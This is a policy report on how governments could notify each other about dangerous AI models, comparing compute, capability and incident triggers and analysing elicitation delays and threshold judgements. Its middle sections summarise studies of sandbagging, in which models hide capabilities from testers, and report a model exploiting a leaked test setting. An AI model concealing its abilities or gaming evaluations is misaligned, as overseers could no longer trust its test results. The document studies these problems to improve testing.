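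If governments sent a notice for every model above a training-compute threshold, they would soon be sending many. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, review it twice a year and aim to cover only the ten to twenty most advanced models. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the compute needed to train a model with dangerous abilities.

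A regulator can change a compute threshold every six months if it has to. Washington and Beijing would probably struggle to do so, and they would first have to choose one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which name a figure. Their thresholds for a ban run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The thresholds for licensing or monitoring, which three of the four specify, run from 10^22 to 10^25. Both ranges span a factor of a thousand, even among people who broadly agree that governments should restrain AI.

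### Dividing the work

States have evaded numerical triggers before. The 2011 Vienna Document, a military openness agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires a government to give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops and to invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. Only troops in the same exercise under a single command count together, so a government can stay below a threshold by holding several smaller exercises at once and describing them as separate. In 2017, Russia and Belarus said their joint exercise Zapad involved about 12,700 troops, about 300 too few to require observers. Several NATO governments believed the real total, including linked exercises, was far higher.

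A developer could do something similar with a training run. Erben and colleagues warn that it might spread the work across several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. They acknowledge that their own counting rule could also hide compute. If a developer built ten models with 10^25 operations each and combined them into one, the rule would count only the largest, which gives 10^25 instead of 10^26. They chose the rule because it is practical, and they know of no sign that anyone is exploiting it.

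*The Closing Window* (2026) says that any training threshold depends on two conditions. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. The first condition would fail if developers learned to train dangerous models across many small sites. Governments could then monitor smaller clusters, but inspections would become harder and more intrusive.

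Supporters of compute thresholds think secret training is unlikely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to its government about it, given the good chance of getting caught. That seems right for a company facing its own regulator. The argument is much weaker between rival states, because the government itself may want to hide the training run, as governments have sometimes wanted to hide the size of military exercises.

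### Waiting for an incident

Governments can agree on an incident trigger more easily because it concerns something that has happened. They do not have to settle how many well-defended systems count as "many", and neither government has to reveal anything about a model that has caused no trouble. If the damage was abroad, the other side may already know about it, in which case keeping quiet would gain little. The United States and China have agreed in principle on an incident channel without defining an incident.

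The drawback of waiting for an incident is the delay. Notice that a model can shut down a power grid would arrive only after a power cut or, with luck, a failed attempt. This delay may be acceptable for a break-in that takes a few days to repair. But if the model had helped someone release a pathogen, or if thieves had copied the model, the notified government could do much less with the news.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, propose a scheme that would act sooner. It puts each incident through eight checks. The first two establish whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. The third sends some incidents to other governments immediately, before anybody has confirmed any harm:

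- a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- somebody has taken a model's weights out of the developer's systems
- the developer has lost control of the model

The remaining checks cover patterns of related incidents, the severity of any harm, its spread across borders and whether anyone can undo it. A near miss that reveals a risk to other developers or countries leads to an alert, a milder step.

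*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the same scheme, gives three reasons that together justify acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For instance, a company can see that its model has explained how to make a weapon, but not what the user does next. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox or certain other diseases. The EU's and California's rules, by contrast, are mostly triggered by harm.

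The team then applied the checks to ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation, two for alerts and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot involving ricin, a poison. Another involved military targeting, which the scheme excluded because existing regulations exempt military uses. The exercise is a useful illustration, but it is weak evidence that the rules would work, because the same people designed the rules and chose the cases. The military exemption would be a serious gap in an agreement between rivals, who presumably worry most about each other's armed forces.

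Under this scheme, Washington would probably have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face at once, as a loss of control. It would not have had to report Astra's possible Critical rating in August, because a test result meets none of the three conditions. Governments could add a fourth condition for a confirmed dangerous capability, but that would be a capability trigger, with all the difficulties of testing.

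### Compute first, then capability

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute as a first filter and base their decisions on capability, as Koessler and colleagues recommend to companies. Transformer supports this approach, arguing that without the filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such danger. Many start-ups could not afford these tests, although the largest companies could.

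In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional AI safety treaty based on this sequence. Developers would have to submit models above a compute threshold to periodic audits during development. AI security institutes or other public bodies would carry out some of these audits, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause development. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield et al. consider American and Chinese membership essential.

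A notification agreement could keep the first part of this treaty and replace the pause with a message. Governments would find that much easier to accept, because no foreign finding could stop work at one of their leading companies. In country A, it might work like this:

1. A few weeks before training, the company tells A's government that the run will pass the compute threshold.
2. The company must then test the model by a fixed date, whether or not it plans to release it.
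3. If the model meets the capability threshold, A notifies B. If it does not, B hears nothing.

The second step matters most because it would stop a company from avoiding a finding simply by never running the tests, though the company might still run them half-heartedly. Under this design, if satellite images had shown B an enormous data centre operating for a year and no notice had arrived, B's officials could at least ask whether the tests had taken place.

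Passing the compute threshold would lead only to a test, so the governments could set the threshold fairly low. A false alarm would take up some of the company's time and money, and B would never hear of it. The number of qualified testers limits how low the threshold can be. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations by various dates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and no institute could examine 2,007 models properly.

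The design also needs a way to cover models below the compute threshold. The European Commission can already designate such models itself. Versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have extended the testing duty to models with abilities similar to those above the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This would catch some efficient models, but only those whose performance someone outside the company could see.

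### Four cases

The table shows what B would hear under each design, assuming the tests are accurate and companies and governments follow the rules. "Capability alone" means a government must report a dangerous capability if somebody finds one, but nobody is required to look for one.

| Model | Compute alone | Capability alone | Incident alone | Compute, then capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute, dangerous | An early notice that does not mention the danger | A notice, if somebody tests the model | Nothing until something happens | A notice after a compulsory test |
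| High compute, harmless | A false alarm | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, after a test at home |
| Low compute, dangerous | Nothing | A notice, if somebody tests the model | Nothing until something happens | Nothing, unless a back-up rule brings in the model |
| Low compute, harmless | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If a model is large and dangerous, a trigger based on compute alone would notify B earliest, but B could not tell that model from the other thirty or so above the threshold. Under the combined design, B would know what the notice was about but would receive it later, because someone must train and test the model first.

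Large models can also be less capable than their size suggests. An analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If B received a notice about every such model, its officials might soon stop paying attention. The combined design would avoid these notices, though it would require some unnecessary tests in A.

Small, harmless models are by far the most common case, and none of the four designs would require notifying B about them. They are also the reason not to fix the capability trigger by requiring tests of every model.

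The combined design works worst for small, dangerous models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that abilities appearing in the most advanced models were likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If a large model crosses the threshold first, B will already have been notified of the ability, so missing the smaller models that follow matters less. But B would have no such earlier notice if the first model to cross were a specialised one, trained cheaply for cyberattacks. If its developer kept the model private, the combined design would not require the developer to test it, and no outsider would see how well it performed. B would probably learn of it only through the incident channel, after somebody had used it.

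## How long after training do dangerous capabilities come to light?

There is no reliable average for the time between training a model and discovering a dangerous capability. In experiments, testers have brought out a hidden ability almost at once by using one correct worked example of the task. Other abilities have appeared only with far more computation, better scaffolding or a later version of the model. If a notification scheme uses compute to select the models a company must test, and the test results to determine whether to notify anyone, it depends on the compulsory test finding what the model can do.

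### Three delays in a row

For country B, the discovery lag has three parts. Testers have to elicit the capability, the developer has to decide what the result means, and the developer's report has to reach its own government and then B. The capability has already been established by the time it is reported, but the reporting time still counts for B because its officials don't learn of the capability until the report arrives.

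Elicitation took up most of the 101 days in the hypothetical case, because the company's leaders saw no results until May. Real figures exist only for the later stages. OpenAI spent 25 days on testing and deliberation before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating, and it took 10 to 40 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. There is no public figure for how long Astra had its abilities before August.

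*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a route for such reports inside the United States. Whoever finds a dangerous capability tells a coordinating office in the government, which passes the important reports to agencies that can prepare defences. This is meant to give those agencies as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they doubt that the law protects them. Too many weak reports would slow the coordinating office down. A notice to a rival government would still have to pass through at least one more ministry.

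O'Brien and colleagues assume that tests exist and will improve, so their proposal could speed up the reporting of a dangerous capability, but not the elicitation that comes before it.

### How a finished model improves

Developers and users can improve a model without training a new one, using the same methods that testers use to elicit a model's capabilities. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted such techniques into five kinds and tried to measure their effects on a single scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*.

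Suppose a developer trains a model with C operations, applies one of these techniques and measures the improved performance. C′ is the number of operations it would have taken to train a model that does equally well without the technique. Then:

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each maths problem, and a copy trained for the task picked the most promising one. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that was used without this method. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation, so the method improved performance by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training computation would have. The table gives one example of each kind.

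| Kind of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other aids | Over 20 on some tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several approaches and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
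| Choosing among solutions | Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would do as well on the relevant task as one trained with 10^26, the figure in California's law.

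These numbers are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments and relied on other teams' papers, and those teams may have chosen tests that favored their own techniques. A gain can also look large only because extra training compute barely helps on a particular test. And most of the techniques improve a narrow set of skills, whereas more training tends to improve nearly everything.

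The survey is also dated, because it covers models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. Developers have since built some of the same techniques into training, especially step-by-step reasoning, so a tester in 2026 would not get a ninefold gain by asking a reasoning model to reason step by step. But the survey's advice to test with the best techniques available still applies.

Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still exclude these improvements from their compute count, partly because customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and nobody could keep remeasuring it. A capability trigger has to account for the improvements because they change what the model can do.

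Scaffolding still made a large difference in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores, published on the same day, for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffolding and 99.9% with scaffolding that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

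ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, so neither score is evidence about cyberattacks. But if a dangerous-capability test had a pass mark of 90% and scaffolding affected its scores in the same way, two competent laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model on the same day. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about the test's configuration unless it includes details of how the testers elicited the capability.

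### Finding an ability that is known to be there

When testers don't find a dangerous capability, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks it or they failed to elicit it. Several teams have therefore hidden a capability in a model and checked whether testers could elicit it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the models without the password.

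Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on others. When the team had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning usually recovered most of the ability, provided that the examples weren't too poor.

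Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality examples, which may be unavailable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. This is a problem for notices about the most dangerous models, because if a threshold refers to a new kind of attack on a hardened target, there may be no expert who can write a correct example for testers.

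*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the search more realistic by adding an opponent. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do. A red team of researchers from UK AISI and other organisations prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

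In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

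Fine-tuning on one correct example of the relevant task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team still struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. That difficulty matters less for a notice, because B needs to know what the model can do, and A doesn't have to establish whether the model was sandbagging.

However, fine-tuning on examples from tasks where the models had been performing normally didn't restore the hidden ability on other tasks. This is less encouraging than the earlier finding that unlocking one group of problems unlocks others. It suggests that testers could miss a cyber ability if all their good examples came from ordinary programming.

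Both experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it would be for a model that hid an ability for its own reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a test model's secret is easy to elicit, success may show only that the test model was weak. The auditing game also used a single blue team and tests with clear right answers. It is good evidence that prompting alone can miss an ability, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning would always find one.

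These experiments also show that the start of the discovery lag depends on what it means for a model to have a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. Suppose that in September somebody writes a better prompt for the model that country A's company finished in March, and with this prompt the model can attack a power grid. By this definition, the model already had the capability in March, so the lag was six months. If the improvement had come from fine-tuning instead, the definition would not count the capability as present in March. An agreement would do better to count its deadline from the day the capability is found, because that date is much easier to establish.

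### The 32-step network attack

UK AISI has the best public evidence on how test conditions affect models' results on cyber tests. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a model starts with network access and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, while the institute's research paper on the simulation estimates 14 hours.

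The testers set a budget of tokens, which the model uses up as it reads, reasons and acts. The attempt ends when the budget runs out. In the table, a completed attempt is one in which the model finished all 32 steps.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
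| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not published as a figure | 6 of 10 |

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that Mythos Preview could not take over the network.

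The newer version of Mythos Preview was another *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved at a different point in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that the newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version in the institute's first report. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would by chance split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

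Results from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the improvement was real. The model's first version could not complete this simulation, which centres on industrial equipment, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always need a new model release.

Neither simulation has active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would successfully attack a well-defended system. A developer whose model completes 6 of 10 attempts on an undefended network still needs time to judge what that result means for a threshold about defended networks.

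Larger token budgets also improve results on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. AISI measures performance by *time horizon*, here the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For the most advanced models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon doubles every four months, that sevenfold difference equals about eleven months of progress.

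The gap varies by field. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. The extra tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on tests of expert knowledge and advanced mathematics, but by only 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations and one software engineering test. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

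AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an exploit. A test that uses little computation is therefore particularly likely to miss dangerous cyberattack capabilities. Extra computation might help less in biology, because a model that only gives advice gets no quick sign of whether the experiment worked, but none of these benchmarks measured help with biological weapons.

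### How far below the threshold an alarm must sit

A developer that tests its models every few months can miss a crossing between two tests. To avoid this, it needs an alarm below the threshold, set low enough that a model just under the alarm at one test won't have passed the threshold by the next. If ability doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, ability grows between tests by:

Growth = 2^(t/d)

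If ability doubles every four months, it grows 1.68-fold between tests three months apart and 2.83-fold between tests six months apart. The alarm must therefore be set at 59% of the threshold (1/1.68) for three-month testing and 35% (1/2.83) for six-month testing.

| Time between tests | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Alarm, as a share of the threshold | Growth, doubling every 8 months | Alarm, as a share of the threshold |
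|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.19 | 84% | 1.09 | 92% |
| 3 months | 1.68 | 59% | 1.30 | 77% |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 35% | 1.68 | 59% |
| 12 months | 8.00 | 12.5% | 2.83 | 35% |

Suppose the threshold is the ability to carry out an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. Quarterly tests would need an alarm set at about 12 hours, and half-yearly tests would need one at about 7. If the company takes a month to interpret the result and the two governments take another month to pass it on, the alarm for quarterly tests has to cover five months of growth instead of three, so it would need to be set at about 8 hours.

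A doubling time of four months for AI models' time horizons is plausible but not established. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months on cyber tasks. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted. They also succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their time horizons precisely.

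The formula also assumes smooth growth, but real models improve in steps. A single training run could take a company's models from below the alarm to above the threshold, however often the company had tested the previous model. The only protection is to test the new model itself, early and more than once.

Testers using a low token budget would have to set the alarm much lower. With the small budget that gave 2 hours instead of 14, they would have to divide by another seven, which puts the alarm for a 20-hour threshold at about 1 hour 40 minutes. If extra computation did not help a particular model, that alarm would go off about 14 months before models reached the threshold. Paying for the larger test would be better. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although a full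 evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

Developers have used margins of this kind, and Davidson and colleagues recommend them, calling them *safety buffers*. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm.

Under a notification agreement, the alarm should trigger only the expensive tests at home. A's government should wait for those results before notifying other governments, unless the agreement calls for a provisional notice.

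### What a notification rule would need

A single test after training isn't enough. Country A would have to require tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and whenever the developer produced a stronger version or a much better scaffold became available. It would also have to require tests of older models that people still use, since newer tools may make them more capable.

The rule must also define what counts as the same model. For example, if A had told B about the first version of Mythos Preview, the rule should make clear whether the newer version needed another notice. Developers save copies constantly, so counting each saved copy as a new model would produce many notices, but counting them all as one model would leave B relying on an out-of-date result. A workable compromise is to name the tested version in the notice, retest later versions that developers or customers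 use, and send an update only when one of them reaches a further agreed level.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to cover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the most advanced closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities, so the result probably understates them slightly. After release, the developer cannot withdraw copies of the weights, and other people can remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for attacks.

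Fine-tuning is cheap enough for many groups to try. A model that its developer honestly tested and found to be below the threshold could cross it a year later, after being fine-tuned on a computer in a third country. The developer and A's government might not know, in which case a duty to notify that begins when one of them discovers the crossing would never apply. The best time to act is before release, when A could require the developer to fine-tune the model as a capable outsider would and base the notice on the result.

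B also depends less on a notice when the weights are public, because its own institute can download the model and test it, as AISI did with two Chinese models. B's officials would still have to spot the model and pay to elicit its abilities.

### Would thorough testing before release be enough?

Supporters of capability triggers can reply that most of this delay comes from poor testing. If a company tested its model with the best scaffolding, a large budget and some fine-tuning before release, it would find the dangerous abilities then, and there would be little left to discover later.

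The evidence partly supports this. One good example restored everything the sandbagging models had hidden, and AISI's costs suggest that a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training can afford the large budgets. Extra computation also stops helping eventually. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens, so more tokens alone would probably have added little.

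*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly concludes, from a wider comparison, that paying for longer attempts can't keep making a small model more capable. It finds that making up for ten times less training takes roughly 25 times more computation on each task, and that performance levels off after some number of tokens in every period it examines.

But a test can use only the techniques that exist at the time. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple, and describe their results as a lower bound. They also found that newer models generally achieve more with large budgets, so a test thorough enough for last year's model may be too short for this year's. The fine-tuning experiments help least with abilities beyond those of human experts, because testers have no correct example to show the model.

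Testing before release can also come too late if the company has already been using the model internally. An agreement could move the first test earlier, to copies saved during training. Testing every copy thoroughly would cost too much, so companies would probably run cheap tests on most of them and reserve the weeks of expert work for any copy whose results raised concern.

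## How can anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

No single test can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers run many tests, most of them easier or safer than the dangerous act, and then people judge whether the results together show that the model has crossed. Their judgement depends on how the threshold is worded, how they count results such as refusals and cheating, and how sure they want to be. A developer may therefore announce a possible crossing weeks before it is willing to confirm one. A notification agreement could account for this delay by requiring a provisional notice and then a confirmed one.

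### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's framework relies on two kinds of evidence. The first is automated tests with *indicative thresholds*, scores that the company sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level. OpenAI then checks the results with "deep dives", such as attacks led by human experts or laboratory studies. According to OpenAI, the final determination "reflects holistic judgment", so no single score decides it. OpenAI gives little detail in the framework about which tests it uses. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, refers readers to the *system cards*, the reports on testing and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with its models. The Frontier Model Forum still lists among the field's open questions how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

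OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports biology tests of whether Astra reaches the High level, at which a model can help novices with known threats. OpenAI asks Astra questions about laboratory work and compares its answers with those of human experts.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
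| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra's unadjusted scores pass two of the four tests. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. The company therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as a success, and by that count Astra passes three. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, excluded refused questions from its scores. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

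For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four newer tests, and Astra did not reach the indicative threshold in any of them. In one, the model had to predict how changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting one was difficult. It has retired an older test partly because of a leak. In that test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model found the number in the name of a setting, which included the words "single_true".

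### The same danger in different words

The table shows how differently seven developers word their biological thresholds in the policies that METR quotes. For companies with several levels, it gives the one closest to OpenAI's High level.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What they could then do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 |
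| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Significant help |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | More expected harm than without generative AI |
| Magic | Non-experts | Make a viable pandemic agent | Expert-level guidance |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex laboratory work for known weapons of medium impact | Help that "uniquely" enables the scenario |
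| G42 | An individual with introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon | Detailed advice, automation of steps or similar help |
| Microsoft | Someone with a general scientific education | Develop and deliver a known threat | Meaningful help |

Suppose a model could guide a first-year biology student through making a known toxin that might kill hundreds of people but could not spread. The model would meet OpenAI's definition and G42's, but not this part of Magic's, which requires a pandemic agent. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what counts as severe. The names of the levels don't correspond either. A model that greatly helped people with little skill make a known weapon would reach the highest of Microsoft's four levels, but only the lower of OpenAI's two.

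Whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a new model could cross the threshold while adding nothing to what other models already offer. If the agreement used the same comparison, country A might have to notify country B about an ability that B's own companies had developed a year earlier.

Cyber thresholds vary too. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on well-defended systems without human help. The Abu Dhabi company G42 begins strict precautions when a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails might meet G42's wording, but OpenAI judged that all its models before Astra were below Critical.

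### Developers change their thresholds

Agreeing on wording once would not be enough, because developers keep revising theirs. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The rewrite dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a response to more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

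Anthropic lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. That makes five versions in 134 days, compared with four in the previous 29 months.

Some of the revisions changed the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons change took effect on 26 May. Two weeks later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 said that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not the next, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The dates alone don't show that the revision affected this conclusion, but an official in a rival country would want to know whether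 the old wording would have led to a different one.

The threshold for AI research raises another problem, because it may not be about a particular model. It concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued on consecutive days. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

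As Zinner says, both statements can be true. But an agreement that required notice when "a model" crosses the threshold would not have required notice on 10 November, whereas one triggered by the company's announcement would have required notice about models that did not yet exist. The two governments would need their own text that could change only if both agreed, and each notice would have to name the version it applied.

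### On which date was a notice about Astra due?

OpenAI's public statements about Astra offer several possible dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, at night | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability |
| 7 August | It publishes this conclusion and says it is pausing Astra work that lacks its stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It says that it is rewriting the framework that defines Critical |
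| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | It declares that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It begins releasing Astra |

If the duty to notify begins when a developer cannot rule out a crossing, it starts on 6 August. If it begins when a model has crossed, the obvious starting date is 1 September, although OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run more tests by then and did not claim that Astra had suddenly become more dangerous that day. The next table applies New York's and California's deadlines for incident reports to both dates.

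| Deadline | Clock starts on 6 August | Clock starts on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 9 August, 25 days before release | 4 September, one day after release |
| 15 days | 21 August, 13 days before release | 16 September, 13 days after release |

A notice that waited for confirmation could have arrived after the release under either deadline. A foreign government also could not have planned around the release date. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined on 1 September to say when the widely available version would come out. OpenAI began the release two days later. Officials in Beijing could read both of OpenAI's conclusions because the company published them. The choice of date would matter much more with a developer that published nothing.

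The evidence for the finding of 1 September was strong, but interpreting it still required judgement. OpenAI used six automated tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop attacks based on known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated, because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but got in using a different one it recalled. On a set of flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

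OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

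Irregular, an outside security company, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's account of the expert-led attacks covers only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable, since both were widely used, well-defended products and Astra needed no expert guidance to break them. But a government that wanted to delay a notice could cite the same system card and argue that two systems are not many, or that Irregular's result is evidence against a crossing.

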